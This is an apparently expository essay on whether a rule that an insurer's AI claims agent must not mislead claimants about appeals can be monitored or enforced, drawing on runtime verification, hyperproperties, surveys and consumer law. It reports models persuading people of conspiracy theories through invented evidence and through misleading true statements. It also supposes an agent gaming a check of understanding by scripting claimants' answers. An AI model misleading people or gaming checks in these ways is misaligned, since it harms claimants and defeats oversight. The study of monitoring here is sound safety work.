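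A narrow list of propositions keeps the monitor from collecting opinions unrelated to appeals. But if the agent leads 3% of claimants to believe that an appeal will cancel their policy, and this belief isn't on the list, the insurer will miss 1,200 mistaken people a month. An open question in the survey could reveal the problem, but people might also use it to write about their health or politics. The outside firm could read these answers, add any new false belief about appeals to the list and discard the rest.

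With aggregate reporting, the insurer sees only percentages for groups. The researchers who analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations similarly worked from summaries of similar conversations. Figures for very small groups can still expose individuals, so the firm might report a figure only when it has at least 100 answers. Of the 2,000 people it surveys each month, about 80 received their letter in translation, and 24 of those reply. The insurer would therefore wait more than four months for its first figure on these people, who are especially likely to misunderstand the letter.

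The firm can use randomised response to limit what even it learns about each person. Each person privately flips a coin before answering whether the decision can be appealed. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. A mistaken claimant then says "no" 75% of the time and a correctly informed one 25% of the time. A "no" raises the probability that a particular person is mistaken only from 10% to 25%. The firm can still estimate the overall share of mistaken claimants because it knows the odds of the coin flips.

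However, the extra randomness makes the estimate much less precise. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 33,200 answers per group instead of 3,840. With an even split and a 30% response rate, the insurer would need five and a half months' worth of claimants. The method might be worth this much data for political opinions, but hardly for a question about appeals.

Deletion limits what anyone can do with the data later. The firm could keep individual answers until shortly after the deadline for appeals, so that it can compare what people believed with what they did, and then keep only the totals. If the insurer discovers a year later that an update misled people who received letters by post, it can't count them unless the firm calculated separate totals for that group before deleting the answers. A claimant seeking compensation would also lose a record of what she believed at the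 time. If the firm has trained a prediction model on the answers, it has to delete the model too, because someone could still use it to choose the most misleading letter.

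## Whether a rule about unobservable beliefs can be enforced

Surveys and randomised trials can estimate how often an agent misleads people, but a safety rule is meant to prevent this. The strictest form of the insurer's rule is that the agent must never cause a claimant to believe falsely that they cannot appeal. Computer scientists have worked out which kinds of rules a monitor can check and which a mechanism can enforce. By their definitions, the insurer can't check this rule for most claimants and can enforce it only by giving up nearly everything the agent is for. Some weaker rules are easier to check or enforce. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

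### Safety properties, monitors and enforcement

A run is the sequence of steps a system takes from start to finish. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens during a run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives two conditions for the bad thing: it must be detectable within a finite time, and no later event may undo it. One example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Once the system makes such a write, the violation is visible and permanent. "Every request eventually gets a response" is not a safety property, because a response could still arrive no matter how long the wait has been. Requiring the response within ten days would make it a safety property.

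A monitor usually has to judge a run before it ends, and it may observe only part of what happens. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, therefore allows three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if the observations so far establish that the run satisfies the rule, "false" if they establish that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise. A rule is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed, some further observations would lead to a definite verdict. This is a modest requirement, since those observations may never come.

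Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, compared published definitions of monitorability and found that they disagree about which rules qualify. For example, the rule that a system never fails and eventually succeeds is monitorable under one common definition but not under several others. Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a scale. The lowest level requires only that a monitor never give a wrong verdict, so a monitor that always answers "undecided" meets it for any rule. Successively higher levels require that the monitor reach a verdict on at least one run, that a verdict remain possible at every point in a run, and that the monitor detect every violation or every success.

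Enforcement requires more than detection. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor each step of a program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. The paper proves that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, because they have no access to the program's future steps or its other possible runs. They can't enforce every safety property, either. For example, "no user waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but stopping the program can't enforce it because the user's wait continues.

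The insurer has no log of everyone's beliefs, and its rule includes the words "because of the agent". If it had such a log, the simpler rule "no claimant ever falsely believes that they cannot appeal" would be a safety property. Correcting a false belief later would not undo the violation, so a monitor could report it at once. Once the right of appeal had expired, the monitor could report that the rule had been kept.

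### Identical records

Suppose Anna and Ben receive identical letters from the agent about identical claims. Both open the letter within an hour, and neither replies or appeals. Anna thinks there is no way to appeal, while Ben knows he can but doesn't want the trouble over £60. The insurer's records of them are the same except for their names.

A monitor's verdict depends only on the record, and nothing in the record distinguishes Anna from Ben, so the verdict must be the same for both. Reporting a false belief would be wrong about Ben and reporting none would be wrong about Anna, so "undecided" is the only verdict that isn't a mistake about one of them. A more capable language model would not help, because it would have the same record.

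Bollig gives an abstract version of this argument, in which an error occurs inside a system and an observer sees only the signals the system emits. In the first of three systems, the signals are the same whether or not the error has occurred, so no observer can ever detect it. The insurer's silent claimants resemble this system. In the second, a distinctive signal follows two steps after every error, as if every mistaken claimant phoned within a week to complain. In the third, the signal always comes, but the delay can be of any length, as if every mistaken claimant eventually found out and complained, perhaps years later when a friend won an appeal. The insurer would then learn of every mistake but could not count on hearing in time.

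Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, state the general condition. Let $H(o)$ be the set of all histories that fit the observations $o$, and let $R$ be the set of histories that keep the rule. Then the best possible verdict is

$$V(o) = \begin{cases} \text{kept} & \text{if } H(o) \subseteq R \\ \text{broken} & \text{if } H(o) \cap R = \emptyset \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

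A verdict is therefore certain only if it is the same for every history that fits the observations. Anna's history and Ben's both fit their shared record, but only one of them contains a false belief.

Further observations can shrink $H(o)$. An honest survey answer on day 14 would distinguish Anna from Ben. But that answer still isn't enough, because the rule includes the word "ever", and someone who knows on day 14 that she can appeal may have thought otherwise on day 3. An appeal isn't enough for the same reason. The insurer can avoid this problem by writing the rule about a single day, such as day 14.

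Some sequences of observations can never settle whether a rule was broken, whatever is observed next. Computer scientists call these sequences "ugly". Anna's record is ugly if her file closes without her having said anything and the insurer never contacts her again.

### Comparing two histories

Suppose a perfect survey shows that Anna was mistaken on day 14. The rule forbids her mistake only if the agent caused it, and, as Holland pointed out, nobody can observe causation for a single person. In the theory of monitoring, the same difficulty appears as a difference between two kinds of rule.

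The rule "Do not write to the network after reading a file" can be checked on each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a rule about the whole set of runs that a system can produce. For example, a rule might require that a program's public output not depend on a secret password. A single run that prints 7 can't show whether the program follows this rule. But if the program prints 7 with one password and 8 with another, and everything else is equal, the two runs together prove that it broke the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of rule 2-safety because two runs are always enough to prove a violation.

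The insurer can check 2-safety rules about its agent, such as a rule that the agent must write the same thing about appeals whatever the size of the claim. To check this rule, the insurer can swap the claim amount as before, but use the same random numbers in both runs. A single pair of letters with different wording about appeals then proves a violation.

This works because the insurer can reset the agent. Clarkson and Schneider explicitly give their observer the power to reset a system at any time and start a new run. Nobody can reset Anna. Let $M_i(\text{letter})$ be 1 if claimant *i* is mistaken on day 14 after the agent's letter and 0 if not, and let $M_i(\text{notice})$ be the same for the plain notice. The agent breaks the rule for claimant *i* if

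$$M_i(\text{letter}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad M_i(\text{notice}) = 0$$

This violation also consists of two runs, only one of which takes place. But if Anna is not mistaken after the letter, the agent has kept the rule for her, whatever the notice would have done. The insurer therefore needs only one run to clear the agent, but both to show that it broke the rule.

The insurer might try to use other people as stand-ins by requiring that, for every claimant the agent's letter left mistaken, there is a claimant with a matching file whom the notice also left mistaken. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for many rules of this form, no monitor can decide from observations alone whether the rule holds. If Anna has no match so far, the monitor can't report a violation, because a match may turn up next month. It can't report success even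 if everyone has a match, because the next mistaken claimant may lack one. The proof covers cases in which a run can't serve as its own match and no single run can refute the rule.

Closing the comparison at the end of the month would make the rule decidable by removing the uncertainty about future claimants. But the rule would no longer be about what the agent did to Anna, because another claimant who matches her age, claim and postcode may still read more carefully than she does.

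Stucki and colleagues get around their own result by giving the monitor a model of the runs that the system could produce. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) also let a monitor construct runs that the system will never produce. In one example, several programs use shared data at the same time, and the outcome must be one that they could also have produced by taking turns. The monitor generates the possible orders of turns and checks whether any of them gives the observed outcome. The answer is reliable because the number of orders is finite and the effect of each operation is known exactly.

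To be safe, the generator would have to produce a set of Anna's possible reactions to the plain notice that includes the one she would really have had. A set wide enough to guarantee this would surely include both understanding the notice and misreading it, which would leave the verdict undecided. A language model playing Anna could force a verdict by producing a single plausible reaction, but nobody could show that Anna would have reacted that way.

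### Evidence that arrives after the belief

Even perfect knowledge of beliefs and causes on day 14 would come too late to prevent anything. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), make this limit precise by dividing events into those that a mechanism can block and those that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A mechanism can enforce this by blocking logins, although it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock.
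- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time, unless the system stops. A mechanism that can only block actions can't enforce this, because the event that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock.

The insurer can block a letter, but it can't stop a claimant from reading a delivered letter or drawing a conclusion from it. It doesn't observe the conclusion either, only a later reply or survey answer, and by then the belief already exists. The insurer can therefore enforce the rule "After a claimant writes that she cannot appeal, the agent may not send her a settlement offer for three days", but not the rule "After a claimant writes that she cannot appeal, she must understand her rights within three days".

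Basin and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that can add actions as well as block them. Such a mechanism could send Anna a correction as soon as her survey answer arrived. This would often save her right of appeal, and the rule "a correction goes out within three days" would become enforceable. But she would already have held the false belief, and she might not open the correction.

In Schneider's theory, a mechanism can always stop a program when it can't rule out a violation, because cutting a program short never breaks a safety property. The insurer's mechanism can't safely do the same, because claimants who receive no letter are mistaken far more often than those who receive the agent's. Simply blocking suspicious letters could therefore leave more people mistaken than sending them would, so the mechanism has to send the plain notice in place of each letter it blocks. Schneider's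 results allow for this, since he finds no material difference between stopping a program and replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one.

### Estimating a hidden quantity

An engineer could object that this argument overstates how much it matters that beliefs are hidden. Engineers routinely keep a quantity within limits without measuring it directly. They measure something else and calculate the quantity from a model.

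Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has an exact test for when this is possible. Suppose *n* numbers describe the state of a system at time *t*, collected in a vector $x_t$, and the instruments show $y_t$, where

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes and *C* describes what the instruments measure. The system is observable, which means that the readings determine the state, exactly when

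$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{\,n-1} \end{pmatrix} = n$$

The rank is the number of independent pieces of information in the readings. For example, the state of a car moving at a constant speed consists of its position and its speed. If an instrument measures only the position, two readings a second apart are enough to calculate the speed as well, so the rank is 2 and the car is observable. If the instrument measures only the speed, the rank is 1, and no number of readings will show where the car started.

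The objection is therefore right that hidden and unobservable are different things. Whether a belief is like the car's speed or its starting position depends on whether it leaves a trace in something the insurer can measure. A claimant's belief leaves such a trace when the claimant writes back. But Anna and Ben give the insurer the same readings, and more readings of the same kind will not tell them apart.

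Real instruments also make errors. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows how to prove safety despite them. In its example, an aircraft must avoid another whose speed it can measure only to within a known error. The pilot may fly straight only if this is safe for every speed consistent with the reading. Otherwise, the aircraft may enter a circular waiting pattern if that is safe for all those speeds.

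A monitor also checks whether the readings still fit the model. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and the model assumes that the other aircraft's speed is constant. Two readings can then differ by at most 0.2. Readings of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.34 pass a test that compares only neighbouring readings. But the first requires a speed of at least 0.45 and the last a speed of at most 0.44, so no constant speed fits all three. A monitor that tracks the range of speeds still possible detects this slow drift.

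Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the monitor finds nothing wrong, the system is still within its safe limits. They also insist that a monitor must act in advance. A collision may be inevitable by the time a car is within a foot of another, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance instead.

The proof depends on several conditions, which claimants meet much less well than aircraft.

| What the proof needs | Aircraft | Claimant |
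|---|---|---|
| A law for how the hidden quantity changes | Equations of motion | No law that holds for every reader of a given letter |
| A sensor with a known maximum error | Readings within 0.1 of the true speed | Answers may be guesses or bluffs, and most people give none |
| Measurement that leaves the quantity unchanged | Measuring a speed doesn't alter it | A question about appeals can correct the belief |
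| A model that includes every important influence | The motion of both aircraft | Relatives, neighbours and websites also change beliefs |
| A fallback that keeps the system safe | A circular waiting pattern | A plain notice, which still leaves 10% mistaken |

The lack of a maximum error is the most damaging of these. If Anna doesn't answer, her belief could be anything from 0 to 1, and a rule that must hold for every value in that range would forbid every letter, including the plain notice.

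Current models of persuasion don't supply the missing law. Experiments like those by Hackenburg and colleagues measure average changes of opinion, which can't bound the reaction of the one reader in a thousand who takes a sentence in an unexpected way. Simulated readers aren't an adequate substitute yet, since they gave misleading results in Google DeepMind's study. A better model could narrow the gap, but to support a proof for every claimant it would need a worst-case limit on its errors, which greater average accuracy doesn't provide.

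A monitor can still use assumptions about beliefs if it also checks them. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that reach definite verdicts about events they never observe. Suppose the insurer assumes that anyone who correctly enters the appeal deadline on its website stays correctly informed for the next ten days. If Anna does this on days 0, 7 and 15, the monitor can conclude that she was never mistaken in the first 20 days, because the three periods overlap. If she writes on day 18 that she has no right of appeal, and means it, the assumption has failed. The monitor then reports a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", and stops relying on the assumption.

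This check is valuable, but only observations can trigger it. If the insurer wrongly assumes that people who say nothing have understood the letter, their silence will never contradict that assumption.

### Four weaker rules

The insurer can give up certainty about each claimant and limit an estimate instead. For a claimant *i* with observations $o_i$, the rule is

$$P(\text{claimant } i \text{ is mistaken} \mid o_i) \le \varepsilon$$

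Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 25%. A claimant who writes "I suppose that's the end of it" has an estimated probability of 40%, by the same Bayesian calculation as before, so the reply breaks the rule. The monitor can always determine whether the rule has been broken, because it calculates the estimate itself. A mechanism can also enforce part of the rule by blocking any letter that the model predicts would push the probability above the limit, but it can't block a claimant's reply that does so.

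The rule assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the people given an estimate of 40% are mistaken. The insurer can test this with a survey. Among 500 silent claimants with an estimate of 11.5%, about 58 should be mistaken. If the survey finds 90, the model is wrong, which is a different problem from breaking the rule.

Even a calibrated model can make the rule useless. If 10% of all claimants are mistaken, a model that assigns 10% to everyone is calibrated overall and never reports a violation. The more informative estimates still miss most mistaken claimants, because most are silent and the estimates for them stay far below the limit. The rule also doesn't address who caused the mistake.

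A group limit does include the cause. Let $m_A$ be the share of claimants who are mistaken on day 14 after the agent's letters and $m_N$ the share after the plain notice. In each month, the rule is

$$m_A - m_N \le \delta$$

With $n_A$ and $n_N$ survey answers, and with hats for the shares found in the survey, the monitor reports a violation if

$$\hat m_A - \hat m_N - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m_A(1-\hat m_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\hat m_N(1-\hat m_N)}{n_N}} > \delta$$

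The monitor reports that the agent kept the rule if the left-hand side is below $\delta$ even with a plus sign in front of 1.96. Otherwise it remains undecided. Suppose $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and the survey finds 14% mistaken with the agent and 10% with the notice. With 4,000 answers in each group, the difference lies between about 2.6 and 5.4 points, so the monitor reports a violation. With 1,000 answers in each, it lies between about 1.2 and 6.8 points, so the monitor remains undecided.

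Unlike Bollig's verdicts, these can be wrong. If the agent is exactly at the limit, chance alone will produce a false report of a violation in about one month in 40. The formula also assumes that the insurer assigned claimants at random, that non-response distorts both groups equally and that claimants don't influence each other. A violation is a property of the month's figures as a whole, so it can't be used to identify individual victims.

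Limiting the rule to a single month also makes violations provable, because later months cannot change that month's result. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of observations can prove that a system violates a limit on its average response time over all runs, because enough fast responses later could always bring the average down. A limit on the agent's average effect over its whole lifetime would have the same problem. After a month with a rise of 4 points, a month with no rise would bring the average back to 2.

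The insurer could also keep the original rule for day 14 and accept that its monitor will often fail to decide. The histories that keep this rule for claimant *i* are

$$R_i = \{\, M_i(\text{letter}) = 0 \ \text{ or } \ M_i(\text{notice}) = 1 \,\}$$

and the monitor applies the three-way test of Ciccone and colleagues to them. In the earlier survey, 600 of 2,000 claimants answered, and 72 of those thought that they could not appeal. If the answers were honest, the agent kept the rule for the other 528, since they were not mistaken. The 72 remain undecided because the notice might have left them mistaken as well, and so do the 1,400 who didn't answer. The monitor reports no violations at all, even if the agent caused most of the 72 mistakes.

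Reporting a violation would require unusual evidence and a further assumption. Suppose Anna writes on 2 May that she will appeal if the insurer refuses her claim. On 4 May the agent tells her that she cannot appeal, and in the survey she quotes that sentence as her reason for giving up. If the insurer assumes that a plain notice would have confirmed what she already believed, every history consistent with the evidence violates the rule. This would be a strong case against the agent, but few files will contain this much evidence.

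Partial monitors of this kind are useful elsewhere. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) discusses a rover that inspects a nuclear facility with limited memory and computing power. A partial monitor can check whether the rover stays out of areas with high radiation, and it stops once it can no longer reach a verdict. The insurer's monitor could similarly stop tracking a claimant whose file has closed without a response from her, which would also let the research firm delete her data early. However, managers may read "no violations found" as good news when the monitor could rarely have found one.

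The remaining option is a rule about the agent's actions that is strict enough to guarantee the rule about beliefs. If $A$ is the set of histories in which the agent obeys the action rule, and $R$ the set in which it keeps the belief rule, the insurer needs

$$A \subseteq R$$

Schneider points out that security mechanisms already work this way. A mechanism that stops programs one run at a time can't exactly enforce a ban on leaking secret information, because that ban is a hyperproperty. Instead, it enforces a stricter rule about single runs that implies no secret information leaks.

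The insurer can guarantee compliance with its belief rule by imposing an action rule that the agent may send claimants only the plain notice, word for word and at the usual time. Each claimant then has the same history with the agent as under the alternative, so the agent can't have caused any false belief. The insurer can know this without a theory of how people read letters. Any other text in an outgoing message would violate the action rule, and a program can detect and block it before anyone reads it.

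Basin and colleagues require a mechanism to be sound and also transparent, which means it must not block anything the original rule permits. The notice-only rule fails the transparency test badly. It prevents about 1,600 additional mistakes a month by blocking every harmless explanation of why the insurer refused a claim, and giving those explanations is the agent's whole job.

A more permissive action rule would let the agent explain the refusal in its own words. The guarantee then depends on no reader drawing a false conclusion about appeals from the explanation, and a reader could easily draw one from a phrase like "our review is complete". The insurer can run a trial to measure how often this happens with letters that obey the rule. If 11% of claimants are mistaken after reading these letters, compared with 10% after the notice, the action rule supports a group limit of two percentage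 points, provided that the trial was large enough and the agent's letters stay similar to those in the trial.

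## Rules that can be enforced, and what to do when a monitor raises an alarm

The notice-only rule guarantees that the agent misleads nobody about appeals, but it also stops the agent from explaining anything. An insurer that wants to keep its agent needs weaker rules about things the insurer can observe, and each of these rules fails to prevent some false beliefs. The insurer also has to decide in advance what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

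### Accurate claims only

An obvious first rule is that the agent must write only true statements. This prevents any belief that depends on a false statement, such as a wrong deadline. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a rule works when a model is trying to mislead.

Their four experiments had 3,996 US participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in the third the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

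| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction, the model promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The instruction made promotion roughly two thirds less effective and hardly affected debunking. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as asked. In many of these, it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello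 and colleagues call paltering.

The fourth experiment compared newer models, which had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when it was told to increase belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro usually complied and raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. Claude was at least as effective as the other two, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. The share of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how much a model misleads people.

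The insurer's agent has no instructions to mislead, so it probably makes few false statements. An accuracy rule would then remove less of the agent's effect on people's beliefs than it did in these experiments. For example, the rule would allow "Our review is complete" because the statement is true.

The experiments also tested corrections. After the model had promoted a theory, participants were told in a second conversation that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

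This is encouraging for the insurer, but the participants received the correction within minutes, during the study. A claimant may receive a correction weeks later and throw it away. A letter that misleads by paltering also contains no false claim to rebut. The insurer's correction should therefore state the right of appeal without explaining what was wrong with the original letter.

### Required facts, AI disclosure and limits on contact

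A rule that requires certain facts to be disclosed helps claimants who would otherwise never learn that they can appeal. It doesn't help the 10% who misunderstand even a plain notice, or correct false beliefs that the notice doesn't mention, such as the belief that an appeal will cancel the policy. Adding a sentence for every possible mistake would make the right of appeal easier to overlook. A short notice on its own sheet, which the agent cannot edit, is probably better than a complete one.

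A rule that the agent must identify itself as an AI prevents a different mistake. A claimant who thinks a senior assessor spent an afternoon on her file may see no point in appealing. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. But telling claimants that software wrote a letter doesn't tell them whether they can appeal. It could also create a new false belief, such as that a computer made the decision and nobody can change it. The insurer could make that belief less likely by adding that a person will consider any appeal, and could test the sentence by randomly leaving it out of some letters.

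Limits on contact are meant to reduce influence that builds up over repeated messages. The insurer might allow the agent one unrequested message a week and forbid settlement offers in the ten days before the appeal deadline. This would stop the agent from repeating its warning about court costs every other day, or from pressing a claimant who has little time left to get advice. It would not stop the first letter from creating a false belief. In Kalla's field experiment, a single open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, so a limit on repetition may miss the larger effect. The limit also needs exceptions for corrections and for answers to the claimant's questions, which it would otherwise block.

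### A check of understanding before the case closes

Unlike these rules, a check of understanding gives the insurer evidence about what a claimant believes. Before the insurer closes a case, the claimant has to state what they could do about the refusal and by when. If they answer wrongly or not at all, a member of staff calls them. Clinicians use a similar method called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain instructions in their own words.

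The insurer can enforce this rule because it closes cases itself. It can't prevent a false belief, but a program can easily keep a file open until it contains a correct answer or a record of a completed call. If the appeal period also stays open until then, a mistaken claimant can't lose the right of appeal before the insurer has checked.

The check can fail in several ways. Claimants can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the question should be open-ended. Someone who answers correctly on day 20 can still be misled on day 25, so the agent should stop sending unrequested messages once a claimant has passed. The agent must not run the check itself. If the insurer rewards the agent for closing files, it could learn to write "reply 'I can appeal until 30 March' to complete your case", and nearly everyone would pass. A claimant may also know that she can appeal but wrongly believe that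 appeals never succeed.

People who can't be reached are the hardest problem. Suppose 24,000 of the month's 40,000 claimants complete the form correctly, and staff reach 10,000 of the other 16,000 by phone. Then 6,000 cases stay open every month, which adds up to 72,000 after a year. The insurer will want a final date, such as a year after the refusal, and on that date some people will lose a right they never knew they had. They will at least have had a year, instead of 60 days, to learn about it from someone else.

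### Enforcing rules outside the agent

An agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In the design by Doshi and colleagues, a separate component intercepts each tool call, and each rule takes one of four forms. The table shows how these forms apply to the insurer.

| Form of rule | Calendar agent in the paper | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: the component always refuses | Private details in an email to a colleague | A deadline that differs from the claim record |
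| Mustlist: the component requires the action | One email to each attendee after a change to an event | A plain notice with every refusal |
| Allowlist: the action goes ahead without approval | The first email to each attendee after a change | An exact quotation of the clause that excludes the damage |
| Confirmation: a person decides | An email that includes private information | A letter that mentions court costs |

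Most of the work is turning a requirement into something a program can check. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. "Don't reveal private information" is too vague for a program to enforce, and a language model that reads the email might not recognise the appointment as sensitive. Doshi and colleagues instead label every detail of an event as private from anyone not attending it, and block anything with that label from emails to those people. The program doesn't have to understand the text because it tracks where the information came from.

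The insurer can use this approach for some of its rules, such as the one about the deadline, which it can take straight from the database. But "unwarranted fear" doesn't come from any particular record, so there is nothing to label. The insurer needs a model's judgment for that rule, and Doshi and colleagues point out that such judgments provide no guarantee.

In Doshi and colleagues' design, the system can refer a decision to a person when a label is uncertain. If 5% of the insurer's letters needed approval, staff would have about 67 decisions to make a day. That is manageable, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many of these requests stop paying attention to them. They also argue that these guarantees are more realistic for agents with a single narrow task, which is another reason not to let the agent that explains refusals also negotiate settlements.

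Checking actions in advance needn't slow an agent down. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a system that compares an agent's requests to change cloud infrastructure with written policies and the actual state of the servers. The policies blocked 93% of unsafe requests, and a further check of whether each request fitted its stated justification caught the rest. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. However, a program can look up the effect of a command to shut down a database. The insurer can expect similar speed when it compares a deadline with its records, but lower accuracy when it judges what a sentence implies.

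### The reasonable reader in law

Consumer law dealt with this problem long before AI, since courts can't directly observe what buyers believe either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a message as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled. The test covers omissions as well as statements. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

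This test replaces Anna and Ben with a standard reader. A letter that gave the impression that a case was over could fail even if every sentence in it was true and Ben had understood it perfectly. The test lets through mistakes that come only from an unreasonable reading, which may include many of those that people make after the plain notice. Surveys can serve as evidence of how people understand a message, so a trial that found 14% mistaken with the agent and 10% with the notice would be useful to a regulator. (State regulators supervise most US insurance, so an American insurer would mainly face their versions of these rules.)

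The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which it judges by harm. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a dissent that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, wrote two years ago about an AI tool that could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The FTC's power over deceptive practices roughly corresponds to a process measure, and its power over unfair practices to an outcome measure. The process measure is much easier to apply to a letter sent yesterday.

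A company can't escape liability by blaming its agent. In September 2026 the FTC's chairman warned AI companies that human operators are accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan writes that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do.

There is more disagreement about how far the deception test should reach into model design. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI developers "likely" commit false advertising if they steer a model's outputs towards objectives that users don't expect. An insurer that calls its agent helpful but rewards it for closing files would be doing something similar. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the proposal also warns companies against altering outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado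 and other states.

Keith Fentonmiller objects in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC's AI policy proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama urge the agency to withdraw it in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), arguing that a government should not decide what is true. This concern is serious when a chatbot answers political questions, but much less serious for an appeal deadline, which the insurer can look up in its own records.

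Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This again requires a comparison with what people would have decided without the technique, but a regulator can act before anyone is harmed because likely harm is enough.

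A claimant who gives up £60 has hardly suffered significant harm, so a letter could fail the American test and still be lawful under Article 5. EU consumer law covers some of these cases by prohibiting commercial messages whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the information is correct.

### What an alarm should trigger

The evidence that the insurer needs before it responds depends on what the response costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose a correction costs £2 and a lost appeal costs the claimant £500 on average. If *p* is the probability that a claimant wrongly thinks she cannot appeal, a correction is worth sending when

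$$p \times £500 > £2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4\%$$

Even after a plain notice, 10% of claimants are mistaken, including an estimated 11.5% of those who stay silent. The insurer should therefore send a correction to everyone except people who have already appealed or otherwise shown that they know their rights.

This calculation assumes that every mistaken claimant loses an appeal and every correction works. More realistically, only 13.3% of mistaken claimants would have appealed if they had known they could, so a false belief costs about £67 on average. If a correction convinces half of mistaken claimants, it saves about £33 per mistaken claimant, and the threshold rises to 6%, which still includes nearly everyone.

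The insurer can therefore send everyone a second plain notice on day 15, without needing a monitor to decide whom to correct. The survey on day 14 will still measure the effect of the original letters, and claimants will have six weeks left to appeal. If 14% of claimants are mistaken, the second notice costs £80,000 a month and saves claimants about £187,000.

But the insurer pays the £80,000, plus the claims from any additional appeals that succeed. If it counted only its own costs, it would never send a correction. A regulator, or a board that accepts the expense, therefore has to set the threshold, taking claimants' losses into account.

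The same calculation gives thresholds for more expensive responses.

| Response | Cost | Loss it prevents if the suspicion is right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a correction | £2 | £33 (works for half) | 6% |
| Hold a letter until someone has read it | £5 | £67 (prevents the mistake) | 7.5% |
| Have a person call the claimant | £10 | £60 (works for nine in ten) | 17% |
| Stop the agent for a month | £30,000 | £53,000 (800 mistakes) | 56% |

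In the earlier example, only 4.3% of the alarms about individual messages were correct, below the 7.5% needed to justify holding a letter. Reading all 835 flagged letters would cost about £4,200 and directly prevent about £2,400 in losses. Reading them may still be worthwhile if it reveals a misleading phrase that the agent uses in thousands of other letters. A cheaper option is to replace the flagged letters automatically with the plain notice and have staff read a sample of the originals.

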